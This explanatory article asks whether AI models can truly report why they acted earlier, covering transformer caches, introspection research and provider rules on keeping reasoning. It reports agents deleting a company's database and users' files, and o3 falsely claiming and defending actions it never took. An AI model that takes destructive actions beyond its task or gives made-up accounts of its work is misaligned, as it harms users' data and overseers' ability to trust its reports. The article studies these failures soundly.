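# Whether an AI system has privileged access to its own earlier reasoning when asked afterwards

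## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on these models. So do AI agents, systems in which the model's output can also run commands on a computer, for example to move or delete files. Users often ask these systems why they did something, and they usually get an answer. Researchers disagree about whether that answer draws on something the earlier work left behind in the model or is a plausible story that any careful reader of the conversation could have written.

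Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a folder. The agent moves some screenshots, renames a spreadsheet and deletes a file called notes_old.txt. In the next message, the user asks why it deleted that file, and the agent answers that the file looked like an outdated copy of notes.txt. Should the user believe this?

Real cases have had more at stake. *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) reported that a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 erased the database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. When the founder asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had acted on its own to "fix" a credential mismatch. In November 2026, an agent asked to renumber pages deleted the syllabus and a year of lecture notes of William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago. The agent blamed its "own carelessness",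 according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. The case closest to the tidied folder is the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441*, in which the investor Nick Davidov alleged that an agent organising a desktop deleted about 15 years of family photos. The owners recovered their files in all three cases.

Of the first two agents' explanations, the credential mismatch is more informative, because it is a possible cause that an engineer could look for in the log. Anyone who deletes the wrong files might be called careless, but that doesn't explain what led to the deletion.

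### How a model produces an answer

A model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. It takes in a stretch of text, called the context, and computes a score for every token that could come next. A selection rule then picks either the token with the highest score or one at random, favouring high scores. The new token is added to the context and the cycle repeats. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, describes this as a causal chain from token history to model state, then to token scores, token selection and the realized next token.

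In the folder case, the context holds the user's request, the list of files, the agent's commands and their results. Each message from the user or the model is a turn. Many models also produce written reasoning, step-by-step text that comes before the answer and that the user often does not see. Like any other text, written reasoning can affect every later word while it remains in the context.

To get from the context to the scores, the model computes long lists of numbers, called internal states or activations, at each word and at each of its many layers. They never appear in the chat, although the system keeps some of them for a time as cached states that the model can use when it processes later words. The model computed a set of these numbers for every piece of the one-line delete command in the log.

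Asking the model "why?" adds new text to its context, so it answers from a different state than the one in which it produced the delete command. Shkolnikov warns that a later explanation does not by itself establish that the reason was present when the model produced the command. The model may have arrived at the reason only after the deletion became part of its context.

### What "earlier reasoning" can mean

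The phrase covers several things, and an answer can be right about one of them and wrong about another.

The most tangible is the written reasoning. Before it issued the delete command, the agent may have written that notes.txt had replaced notes_old.txt and the older file could be deleted. If that line is still in the context when someone asks the question, the agent can repeat it, but so can anyone else who has the line.

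The model's internal computation produces the words. The ending "_old" may have raised the score of the delete command without any text mentioning it, or something less sensible may have raised it, such as the file's place at the bottom of the list. An explanation of this computation is true only if it names what actually changed the scores, and even tidy written reasoning may not do that.

Training also leaves dispositions in the model, such as a tendency to treat "tidy" as permission to delete, or to finish a job without asking. These are stored in the model's weights, the fixed numbers that training sets, so they existed before the folder was opened. Models can sometimes report them. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) cites work by Betley and colleagues, who trained models toward particular habits, such as making risk-seeking decisions, and found that the models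 could describe those habits when asked. However, a disposition explains why an act of this kind was likely, not why this file was deleted on this occasion. A model that can report its dispositions may therefore explain an act correctly without remembering anything about it.

### Retrieval, reconstruction and confabulation

Suppose the agent gives the same answer as before, that the file looked like an outdated copy. It could have reached that answer in more than one way.

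Retrieval means answering a question about the past by reading a trace, which is a state that the past event left. The agent might read its line of written reasoning, or a cached state that carries the effect of "_old" on the decision. In retrieval, the answer depends on the trace. If the agent had deleted the file for another reason, the trace would have been different, and so the answer would have been too.

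Reconstruction means working out what probably happened from present evidence and general knowledge. The agent has the delete command and both file names in its context, and its training text contained many examples of people deleting old copies. From these it can infer a likely motive, and the inference may well be correct. But if the agent deleted the file because of its place in the list, it would still say the file was an outdated copy, because the visible evidence would be the same.

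Confabulation is a false or ungrounded account that comes without any sign of intent to deceive. The agent might answer that it opened both files and compared them line by line, when the log shows that it opened neither. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, give a real instance. They asked Google's Gemini for a short poem about elephants and a description of its creative process. The description included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model had no means of doing. Comșa and Shanahan think it most likely that the model was imitating the many human accounts of writing in its training data. (People confabulate about their own motives too.)

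Retrieval and reconstruction are ways of producing an answer, while confabulation is a defect in the answer, so the categories can overlap. For example, a poor reconstruction that the agent presents as a memory is a confabulation. An answer can also combine one retrieved detail with a good deal of invention.

The wording of an AI's explanation seldom shows how the explanation was produced. In the AI Weirdness post *ChatGPT will apologize for anything*, the blogger asked ChatGPT to revisit a conversation that had never taken place, in which it had supposedly urged a start-up to hire a giraffe as chief executive. ChatGPT had no trace of such a conversation to draw on, so any explanation or apology for the advice had to be invented, however sincere it sounded. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, makes the general point that conversation alone cannot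 distinguish genuine introspection from confabulation.

### Privileged over whom?

Philosophers use the term privileged access for a way of knowing one's own mental states that other people do not have. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with hunger. You know you are hungry without observing your own behavior, whereas others have to go by your expression, your words or a physiological measurement. The paper defines a strict version for language models, which requires both that an observer who knows only the model's input and output texts cannot reliably recover the quantity in question, and that the model can access it because its internal states encode it.

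The definition names an observer because access is privileged only in comparison with somebody else's, and the result depends heavily on who that is. If the system hides the written reasoning from the user who reads the chat, the agent may explain the deletion better than the user can simply because it has more text. That advantage may disappear if the user can read the hidden text too. A fairer comparison is with another language model that has exactly the same text and knows roughly as much about files and folders. If the agent still does better, its advantage must come from something other than the text. The most demanding comparison is with a person who holds the model's weights and can run the model over the same conversation and measure its internal states directly. That person may be able to learn everything the model can about its earlier reasoning, though the model may still be able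 to find it out with less work.

For this reason, *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) includes the amount of computation in its definition of introspection. A process counts as introspection if it yields information about a model's internal states more reliably than any process that uses the same amount of computation or less and is available to a third party without special knowledge of the situation. A self-report can meet this definition without being perfectly reliable.

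Song and colleagues argue against a "lightweight" definition from Comșa and Shanahan, under which a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links the state to the report. Comșa and Shanahan's example is sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of the next word is. A model satisfies their definition if it writes a sentence, looks at how wild the sentence is and correctly infers its own temperature setting. Song and colleagues compare this to an experimenter taking a sleeping man's temperature and showing him the reading when he wakes. The man can now report correctly whether he has a fever, but nobody would call that introspection, since anyone could read the same thermometer.

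They then tested four GPT and Gemini models. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after being asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low temperature after being asked for a "factual" one, largely regardless of the actual setting. They also judged their own temperature no more accurately than other models did from the same prompt and sentence. The result concerns one rather obscure setting in models from 2024 and 2025, so it does not rule out privileged access to other things. It does show that a self-report can easily look introspective until someone compares it with another model's judgment.

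For the deleted file, a method that takes equal effort is to paste the conversation into a second model and ask it why the agent deleted notes_old.txt. If the second model identifies the true cause as often as the agent does, the agent's answer has no privilege under this definition. A laborious analysis of the agent's activations would not count against the answer, because it takes more effort. One odd consequence is that if researchers found a very easy way to read the cause from the activations, the agent's answer would stop counting as introspection even though nothing in the agent had changed.

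Lindsey sets four criteria for a model's description of its own internal state. The first, accuracy, requires the description to be true. Another, grounding, requires it to depend causally on the state, so that a different state would have produced a different description. A model that correctly describes itself as a transformer (the standard design for language models) may only be repeating what it learned in training, in which case the description is accurate but not grounded. Lindsey tests grounding through concept injection, adding a pattern for a known idea to the model's internal states and checking whether its reports change.

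Internality requires that the state's influence on the report not pass through the model's earlier output. A model that notices its strange replies and concludes that somebody has tampered with it fails this criterion, because any reader could draw the same conclusion. The last criterion, metacognitive representation, is the hardest to define. An experimenter might stimulate a model so that it is inclined to produce the word "love", then ask what it is thinking about. The model begins "I am thinking about" and the inclination supplies the next word. The report is true and the state caused it, but the model represented nothing about its own state until it had produced the word. Lindsey requires that the model represent the fact about itself internally before or while it reports it, and concedes that the experiments offer only indirect evidence of this.

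Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, likewise hold that privileged access is necessary for introspection but not sufficient. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal quantity passes a threshold. Such a rule could be very reliable without monitoring the state as such. This is a serious objection to strong claims about self-awareness, but it matters less to the owner of the deleted file, who would benefit from a reliable alarm however it worked.

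The time gap matters more to that owner. The philosophical definition concerns a person's current states, and the deletion is in the past. An agent could report its present state perfectly and still describe only how it now interprets the deletion. Access to earlier reasoning therefore also requires that the state behind the answer carry information from the earlier event. Retrieval and privilege can also occur separately. An agent that repeats its written reasoning retrieves something real, but it fails the internality condition, and another reader of the same line could report it equally well. An agent that correctly describes its own habits may know something that no reader of the chat could guess, without retrieving anything about this file.

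### A flat denial and an objection

Some people in online discussions argue that chatbots do not know why they did anything. The interface keeps no memory between calls, so the calling program has to resend the whole conversation each time. They conclude that a chatbot keeps only the words it wrote and immediately loses the process that produced them, so any later explanation can match that process only by coincidence. They add that training does not help, because it provides many human justifications to imitate and does not reward accurate accounts of the model's own workings. However, they accept that reasoning written out before an answer is a more reliable explanation, because models often use it.

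*Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) gives an academic version of the argument. When a user asks a model to explain an output, the explanation is just another run of the model, with no privileged standing over that output. Sarkar calls these explanations "exoplanations" because they remain outside the process they appear to describe. But the argument is conditional, since Sarkar reasons that an explanation cannot reflect the activations behind an output if the model has no access to them when it explains.

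The usual objection denies this. Apart from the random draw that selects each word, a model is deterministic, so the same weights running over the same text should give the same numbers. When the user adds a question, the model rebuilds the states behind the earlier words as it processes them, and those states can influence the answer. If so, the lack of memory in the interface proves much less than it seems to.

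Defenders of the denial can reply that a model has a limited number of layers, so a conclusion that took nearly all of them to reach the first time may form too late to be of much use the second time. They can also reply that a model draws useful conclusions about earlier text even when somebody else wrote it. The states it rebuilds over the delete command might therefore represent how "_old" influenced the decision, or only that files with such names are usually out of date, which a different model reading the log would also infer.

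## What a model stores while it works, and what the text alone can restore

If the agent can recover anything about its decision to delete notes_old.txt, it must use what the model stores from one word to the next. Most current language models are transformers or close relatives, and a transformer stores a lot of information.

### One step through a transformer

Just before the agent writes the name of the file it is about to delete, its context is a row of tokens. For each token, the model looks up a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics…* (Pakniyat, 2026) uses GPT-2 small, an early open model, as its worked example. In that model, the vector has 768 numbers and the stack has 12 layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector, so the vector at each position is a running total.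 *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this total the residual stream. Whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it.

A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, and a feed-forward network then works on each position separately. For attention, the layer multiplies the vector $x_i$ at position $i$ by three matrices of trained weights, which gives a query, a key and a value:

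$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i$$

The query works like a search request and the key like a label on a drawer. The value is what the drawer contains. The layer compares the query at position $i$ with the key at every position up to and including $i$, and turns the results into weights that add up to 1:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})} \qquad \text{for } j \le i$$

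Here $d$ is the length of a key. Positions after $i$ get a weight of zero, a rule known as the causal mask. The layer then takes the weighted average of the values and adds it to the running total:

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

These formulas leave out some constants and a rescaling step. Each layer also runs several copies of the operation in parallel, called heads, each with its own matrices. In the folder case, when the agent is about to name a file, the query at that point might match the key at "_old", and the value stored there would then contribute to the vector that determines the next token.

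Every later token needs the same keys and values, so the software stores them as cached states. It does not store the queries, the attention weights or the inner values of the feed-forward networks. The cached states therefore do not record which earlier words an attention head drew on, although the effect of those words persists in the keys and values of the layers above.

Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, work out the size of the store for Gemma 3-4B-IT, an open model from Google. It has 34 layers with four key-value heads each, and each key or value has 256 numbers of two bytes. Counting both keys and values, one token takes up

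$$2 \times 34 \times 4 \times 256 \times 2 = 139{,}264 \text{ bytes}$$

or about 136 KB. The token itself is tiny by comparison. Picking one item from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes $\log_2 128{,}000 \approx 17$ bits, roughly two bytes, so a store of this size is about 65,000 times larger than the word it belongs to. It would be natural to conclude that the store must hold a good deal that the text does not, but this turns out to be wrong.

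### Why the text fixes the cached states

The proof goes layer by layer. Pakniyat gives it in full, and *Knowledge Packs* (2026) gives a one-paragraph version. It assumes fixed weights, a causal mask and position encodings that depend only on a token's place in the sequence.

Before the first layer, the vector at a position depends only on the token there and its place. Now suppose that when the vectors enter some layer, those at positions 1 to $i$ depend only on the first $i$ tokens. The layer computes their queries, keys and values with fixed matrices. Position $i$ takes in values only from positions up to $i$, because the mask gives all others a weight of zero. The feed-forward network handles one position at a time and so brings in nothing from elsewhere. The vectors that leave the layer therefore also depend only on the first $i$ tokens, and the same step carries the result to the top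 of the stack. If $C_i$ stands for all the keys and values at position $i$, then

$$C_i = F_W(t_1, t_2, \dots, t_i)$$

where $t_1$ to $t_i$ are the tokens and $F_W$ is a function that the weights $W$ determine completely.

The conditional entropy $H(C \mid t, W)$ is zero, which means that someone who knows the text and the weights has no uncertainty about the cache. *Sequential KV Cache Compression via Probabilistic Language Tries* (2026) draws the same conclusion and adds that any randomness in the cache comes from randomness in the tokens. So the cached states contain no information about the deletion beyond what the text and the weights together contain.

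Qasim and colleagues checked the result on six open models with between 135 million and 4 billion parameters. Each model wrote 30 tokens with the cache and 30 without it, always choosing the token with the highest score, and the two outputs matched exactly every time. They also built a system that stores one 5 KB vector per token and rebuilds the 136 KB of keys and values from it when needed. The test was short and the models were small, but the proof does not depend on size.

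When the user asks about the delete command, the question comes after the command, and the mask prevents it from affecting any earlier position. The states over the command are therefore the same with the question as without it. The proof thus also answers the common objection that a model can't "replay" the states that produced the command because they are gone and the model, now reading a longer text, computes something different.

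Another version of the objection is that the model wrote the command one token at a time but later reads it all at once. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *information flow in transformers*, explains why this makes no difference. At each layer, a token's computation uses results from earlier tokens only up to that same layer. The model can therefore process the tokens one after another, or all together one layer at a time, and perform the same computation either way. Training relies on this, because it runs over whole texts in parallel but has to prepare the model to write one token at a time.

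The rebuilt states will differ if the text before the delete command has changed. This happens when the provider strips out the written reasoning before the next turn, or when the conversation outgrows the context and the software drops the oldest messages. The states will also differ if the company has replaced the model between the two messages, because the new model processes the old text with different weights.

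### Information and work already done

The proof shows that the text and the weights together determine the states. A reader of the chat has only the text, so the proof doesn't show that a chatbot has only its words to go on, as some people argue. It also doesn't account for how much work it takes to get from the text to the states.

The clues in a sudoku puzzle fix the whole solution, so the completed grid contains no information that the clues lack. But reading a number off the completed grid is faster and more reliable than working it out from the clues. Cached states resemble a partly completed grid. While the model was processing the list of files, it may have worked out that notes.txt and notes_old.txt were two versions of the same thing, and the states at those positions may hold that result. When the user asks why the file was deleted, the model can use the result without deriving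 it again. If the software has discarded the cache, the model rebuilds it in one pass over the conversation before writing the first word of its answer. Song and colleagues' definition compares processes by the computation they use, so having such results already available could count as privilege.

The weights give the model a second possible advantage. A different model that reads the same log computes $F_{W'}(t)$ with its own weights $W'$, so its states reflect its own tendencies. Perhaps "_old" pushed the agent toward deletion, whereas the other model would have paid more attention to the date on the file. Only a model with the agent's weights can restore the agent's earlier states by recomputing them from the log.

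This privilege is unusual because it comes from the agent's weights rather than from having carried out the deletion. A fresh copy of the agent that had never touched the folder would rebuild exactly the same states from the log. The agent may therefore know something about the deletion that an outsider does not, but a fresh copy with the same log would know just as much.

A deterministic cache can hold a decision that the model never wrote down, if that decision follows from the text. For example, if the request to think of a number reliably puts the model in a state that favours 48213, that state is in the cache, and running the text again will reproduce it. Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026), in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, therefore overstate what determinism proves when they argue that if a model decides on a number without writing it down, the decision "leaves no trace anywhere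 in the hardware". They are right about a random choice, since chance enters the computation only through the token that the model emits. When they asked ChatGPT's voice mode to think of a five-digit number and score their guesses, it contradicted its own answers in all five games. These failures suggest that the assistant had no such preference or couldn't use it, but the mathematics of the cache would have allowed either outcome.

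### The layer limit

Depth still limits how the model can use its earlier computation. Each layer can read only the keys and values that the same layer computed at earlier positions. Suppose a 34-layer model reaches a conclusion about notes_old.txt in layer 30. The conclusion first appears in the keys and values of layer 31, so the model cannot use it when processing the user's question until that layer. That leaves four layers to connect the conclusion with the word "why" and turn it into the beginning of an answer.

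nostalgebraist describes the resulting trade-off. What the early layers stored is available early, with many layers left to work on it, but little processing has gone into it. The late layers stored the products of much more processing, which become available when there is little time left to use them.

Later tokens cannot read the last layer's output, because there is no layer above it to store the result. That output can affect them only through the chosen token, which carries at most about 17 bits and usually far fewer, since a token the model was almost certain to choose conveys very little information. If the model had given notes_old.txt a probability of 60% and another file 40%, the log would show only the file it chose. Recomputation produces the final scores at that position again, but later tokens still cannot access them.

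How much this limit matters depends on which layers did the relevant work. If a reason formed in the middle layers, many later layers can still read it. If it formed near the top, there may be no layers left that can read it, and the model would have to infer it again from what the lower layers stored, possibly with a different result. Writing the reason down avoids the limit, because a written token goes back in at the bottom layer and every layer can use it. This is one reason that step-by-step written reasoning can support longer chains of thought than a single pass.

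### What later states retain

The architecture allows a model to read its earlier results when it produces a later answer. Whether models do so is an empirical question, and two studies from September 2026 suggest rather different conclusions.

Wu and Shomali (2026), in *Written as a Record, Read as an Address*, gave three small open models short texts about boxes. A text might state that Box F has the needle, then give an instruction to swap the contents of Box F and Box B. Wu and Shomali then blocked the model from reading the lines that listed the contents, leaving only the swap instruction visible, and asked what was now in one of the boxes. Because the instruction mentions no items, any correct answer had to come from the states the model had computed over the instruction while the other lines were still visible.

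The models named the right item at most 6% of the time. Wu and Shomali then trained a small add-on that changed how the model read the cache while answering, without changing the cached states. Accuracy rose to between 75% and 100%. The same amount of training on the same examples, but with nothing hidden, never raised a model's accuracy above 25%. So the cached states over the swap instruction already contained the information, and the models had mostly failed to retrieve it.

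A second task used lines of code such as a = b + 1. In Llama-3.1-8B, the trained reader recovered the value of b from the states at a single token, the letter "b", mainly in layers 12 to 15 of 32. Those layers are early enough that the layer limit is not much of an obstacle. The untrained model used the same states, but mostly to locate the visible line that gave the value. When that line was hidden, the model seldom used the value it had stored.

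Wu and Shomali acknowledge that the add-on may have calculated the answer from the states instead of looking it up. Accuracy also fell to between 3% and 17% on numbers from 30 to 45 after training on numbers from 10 to 25. But if the pattern holds more widely, the agent could have a usable trace of what led it to delete the file, stored a few tokens away, and still answer the user by rereading the file names and reconstructing a reason.

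Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Positions Are Not Facts*, found that untrained models do rely on stored results in some circumstances. They gave three models 600 histories in which later records updated earlier ones. In one history, the creator of the character Abe Sapien is Mike Mignola, who works for Dark Horse Comics, until an update changes the creator to Andrew Stanton, who works for Pixar. The researchers hid the old record about the creator, which provided the link to Dark Horse Comics, but left the company's name visible elsewhere. They asked the models who had employed the creator according to the earlier records.

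The models often answered correctly when the later states were left unchanged. Accuracy on questions about the earlier facts dropped sharply when the researchers recomputed those states with the old record hidden and every token kept in its original position.

| Model | Old record hidden, later states kept | Later states recomputed without it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 74% | 33% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80% | 60% |
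| Qwen3-32B | 82% | 45% |

Moving the existing states to new positions without recomputing them changed accuracy by about one percentage point at most, so the loss came from rebuilding the states. But both Qwen models did better on questions about the current facts after the states were rebuilt, which suggests that traces of the old facts had interfered.

The two studies' results are more compatible than they appear. Nearly all the net loss from rebuilding occurred in the 520 of 600 histories where the old answer was still in the visible text, so a stored pointer to the right name would have been enough to find it. Wu and Shomali's models also used stored pointers, but failed when they had to produce a value that was no longer visible. If this reading is right, a model's cached states are better at helping it find information in a conversation than at supplying information the conversation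 lacks. Explanations that cite a visible cause, such as a file name, would then deserve more trust than those that cite an unwritten one.

Zhou and colleagues' experiment also produces a case that the simple argument about text does not cover, in which the later states were computed from the original text but part of that text was no longer available. The cache still held something that a reader of the remaining text would have lacked. This should be rare in an ordinary chat service because, as Kocakir and Ugurdag point out, providers reuse stored states only when the beginning of the text matches exactly. If a passage is cut from the conversation, the system has to recompute everything after the cut, and any trace of the passage disappears with the old states.

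### Chance and rounding

The argument takes the text as given, but chance usually plays some part in writing it. A model turns its scores $z_j$ into probabilities with a temperature $\tau$:

$$p_j = \frac{\exp(z_j/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(z_k/\tau)}$$

At temperatures close to zero, sampling almost always picks the highest-scoring option. At higher temperatures, it might have picked "delete" even if that had a probability of only 30%. The model computed its states before the draw, so they would have been identical if the draw had gone the other way, and nothing in them shows that the outcome was luck. They may show that more than one action was a candidate. An honest explanation would then be that deletion was one of the likely actions and chance selected it, which is not the kind of reason people usually expect.

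Rounding causes a smaller problem. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last few. Qasim and colleagues' exact match therefore requires the same order of operations. A server that handles many requests together, or that rebuilds a long conversation in parallel, may use a different order and produce slightly different states. When two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one the model picks. Rounding matters much less for a later explanation, since the delete command is already in the text and any substantial reason for it should survive small differences between the rebuilt states and the originals.

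### Models with a fixed-size memory

A cache that grows with every token becomes expensive in long conversations, and some newer models replace part of it with a recurrent state. This is a block of numbers of fixed size, which the model updates at every token:

$$S_i = G_W(S_{i-1}, x_i)$$

*Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and Nemotron 3 Super as large examples of models with a recurrent state. Both are hybrids that also have ordinary attention layers with their own cache. If the recurrent state starts empty, the text and the weights still determine it. But a key or value belongs to a particular token, while each number in a recurrent state mixes contributions from many tokens, and later updates can fade or overwrite them, so the model can't look up what the state contained when it processed "_old".

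If a service drops old messages but carries a recurrent state forward, the state also still reflects text that neither the user nor the model can see. Fu and colleagues found that a program with access to part of the state could infer private facts about a user after the conversation had moved on to public topics.

In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) had two small hybrids, Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B, process a passage. They then erased either the attention cache or the recurrent state and asked a question. With only the attention cache, the models kept 64% to 98% of their normal accuracy at looking up items from a list or small dictionary. With only the recurrent state, they got none right. For instructions about which language to answer in, the recurrent state alone preserved 70% to 80% of normal performance,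 and the attention cache alone preserved about 1%. In one example, a model told to answer only in French correctly named French as the required language from its attention cache but kept replying in English.

The recurrent state also produced false memories. Models with only the recurrent state tended to report that "sleep" had been on a list that included "bed", "pillow" and "dream", and to accept "sunlight" after a list with "sunflower" and "moonlight". With the attention cache, they rejected both words. Erasing one memory puts the model in a condition that did not occur in training, which could account for some of the failures. But the division between facts and language also appeared when the researchers combined the recurrent state from one passage with the attention cache from another, without erasing either.

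This division makes it harder for a hybrid model to answer questions about its past reasons. The part that best preserves how the model was inclined to act preserves details poorly, and the part that can recall an instruction word for word may not be what made the model follow it. An agent built on such a model could quote "tidy the folder" accurately and still be wrong about how the instruction affected its behavior.

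### Models that reason without words

Some experimental models do part of their reasoning by feeding a vector back into the first layer, instead of choosing a token and feeding that back as an ordinary model does. In a model the size of Gemma 3-4B-IT, the vector would contain 2,560 numbers and take up 5,120 bytes, compared with about two bytes for a token. This loosens the layer limit considerably, because a result from the last layer can return to the first without being converted into a token.

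It also means that the visible conversation no longer determines the cached states, which now depend on the vectors as well. If the process involves no randomness, a machine with the weights can regenerate the vectors by repeating the reasoning from the prompt for the same number of steps, but not by just processing the visible text again. Wu and Shomali mention work by Ding, Huang and Yang (2026), who tested which cached states carry this unwritten reasoning forward in such models. If the folder agent worked this way, its log would omit part of the reasoning itself. The agent would lack that part too if the software had discarded the vectors before the user asked about the file.

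## When the written reasoning is still there at the time of the question

The layer limit doesn't apply to written reasoning, because it goes back into the model as text. But a model can reread it only if the software includes it in the context for the next answer. That depends on the provider's rules, the developer's settings and sometimes which model answers.

Developers usually reach these models through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. The developer's program can sometimes point to a copy of the conversation the provider has stored, instead of resending the whole thing with each message. OpenAI still counts and bills all the earlier input tokens as input each time, according to its *conversation state* guide, so the stored copy isn't a separate memory for the model.

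Most providers don't let developers read the full reasoning that their programs pass back to the model. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the Claude API returns reasoning in "thinking blocks", each with an encrypted copy of the full text and, if the developer wants one, a readable summary. The developer's program sends the block back unchanged, and Anthropic's servers decrypt it so that Claude receives the full reasoning. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a similar system with an encrypted signature and an optional summary. The Chinese company DeepSeek returns its models' reasoning as ordinary text. With Claude or Gemini, then, the owner of the deleted file may be questioning a model that has a record the owner has never seen.

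### From removal to keeping

In 2025, a model's earlier reasoning was usually removed from the conversation. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* (2025) told developers that the reasoning of o3 and o4-mini disappeared after each turn, and that the API would ignore it if they sent it back later. OpenAI had trained the models to work without it. The exception was tool use, where a model issues a command, waits for the result and carries on. Keeping the reasoning between those steps improved results by about 3% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* similarly tells people who run its open models themselves to keep the reasoning during tool calls and drop it after the final answer. An older Anthropic guide, from the Claude 4.6 period, also described automatic removal as normal.

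By late 2026, the defaults had moved a long way towards keeping earlier reasoning. The current rules are in Anthropic's *Thinking* page, OpenAI's reasoning guide, Google's *Thought Signatures* and DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*.

| Provider | Keeps reasoning from earlier turns | Removes or ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.5 and later Opus models, Sonnet 4.6 and later Sonnet models, Haiku 5.5, all Fable and Mythos models | Earlier Opus and Sonnet models, Haiku models up to 4.5 |
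| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 family | Models released before GPT-5.6 |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash onwards, if the developer sends the signatures back | When the developer clears the signatures |
| DeepSeek (V4) | When the model called a tool before the user's next message | When it called no tool |

Developers can change most of these defaults. OpenAI has a setting that hides earlier turns' reasoning from models that would otherwise use it. Google suggests clearing old signatures to save money in long conversations. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes an optional feature that, unless the developer specifies otherwise, clears the reasoning from all but the latest turn, even on models that would normally keep everything. So you can't tell from the model's name alone whether it had its earlier reasoning when it answered.

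### Reasoning kept

Suppose an agent writes that notes.txt has replaced notes_old.txt, then deletes notes_old.txt. When the user asks why the file is gone, the software sends the agent that line along with the question, so the agent can look up the reason.

Anthropic's security rules provide some indirect evidence that models can reproduce such a record. A support article also titled *Preserved thinking* explains that people were trying to extract Claude's reasoning to train other models on it (distillation). One trick was to alter earlier messages so that Claude would write out its hidden reasoning in plain text. On its newest models, Anthropic now checks that nothing before the block has changed. This wasn't a memory experiment, but the precaution would make little sense if the model could not copy out reasoning from an earlier turn.

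The user may not get to read the reasoning even when it is still there. Anthropic warns that several recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2, might refuse a request to put their internal reasoning in the reply. A model's explanation can also leave out what its reasoning contains. Checking the explanation against the summary of the reasoning is of limited help, because a different model writes the summary and Claude never receives it. If the two disagree, the user can't tell which one departs from the original reasoning.

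The record gives the agent an advantage over this user but not privileged access, since anyone else with the same text could find the line about notes.txt just as well. Giving someone else the text is easy with DeepSeek's models, because the developer already has the reasoning in readable form.

### Reasoning removed after the turn

An agent normally keeps its reasoning while it is still working. Anthropic counts the whole run of commands and results as a single turn, which ends when Claude completes its response. The user's next ordinary message starts a new turn and, on Claude models that keep only the current turn's reasoning, causes the API to remove the earlier reasoning. If that message is "Why did you delete notes_old.txt?", the API removes the reasoning that might have answered it.

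The agent still has the request, the file list, the delete command and whatever it told the user afterwards. It no longer has the line about notes.txt. Its cached states don't contain any trace of that line either, because the system has to recompute them once the text has changed.

Anything the agent now says about that reasoning is an inference from the visible text, however confident it sounds. The inference may be good, and might be better than a different model's, because the same weights that produced the original reason may well produce it again from the same file names. But "I saw that notes.txt was newer" would still be a guess, and the user couldn't tell that from the first-person wording.

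In an online discussion, one user described giving o4-mini and DeepSeek's R1 an old puzzle in which twenty villagers stand in a circle and every seventh one steps out until one remains. Both correctly answered 3. R1 had worked through the eliminations in the chat, and when the user asked for round 17, it repeated the passage word for word. o4-mini had shown only the number. When the user asked whether the answer had simply popped up, it replied that it had applied the standard formula "in my head". That explanation is plausible, but neither the user nor, under OpenAI's rules at the time, the model could check it.

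Under DeepSeek's current rule, whether a model's earlier reasoning remains available to it depends on whether it called a tool. An agent that deletes a file has called a tool, so the developer must send its reasoning back in every later turn, or the API returns an error. If a user instead asks a chatbot which files are safe to delete, and it recommends notes_old.txt without calling a tool, the API ignores the reasoning behind that advice from the next turn on. The same model may have chosen the file for the same reason in both conversations, but it has a record of that reason only in the first.

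An agent can also keep its written reasoning but lose the evidence behind it. Anthropic offers developers a way to clear old tool results, such as file listings, once a conversation passes 100,000 tokens. By default, it keeps the three most recent results, replaces each older one with a placeholder, and leaves the commands in place. The agent could then still read its own statement that notes_old.txt was a duplicate, but could no longer see the file listing it had based that statement on.

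### What Transluce found in o3

The best-known examples of a model defending invented claims about its past actions come from the period when removing earlier reasoning was standard. In April 2025 the research lab Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, which tested an early version of OpenAI's o3. The model repeatedly claimed to have taken actions it had not taken, and defended these claims when questioned. In 71 transcripts it claimed to have run code on a laptop outside the chat. No such laptop existed, so there was no trace of its use to retrieve.

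Transluce proposed several causes. One was that o3's earlier reasoning had been removed, so when asked how it had reached an answer, it could see the answer but not the work behind it, and made up an explanation. Another was that training that rewards correct final answers can also reward confident guesses. A third was that chatbots tend to go along with the user, and a question such as "how did you run the code?" assumes that the model ran some.

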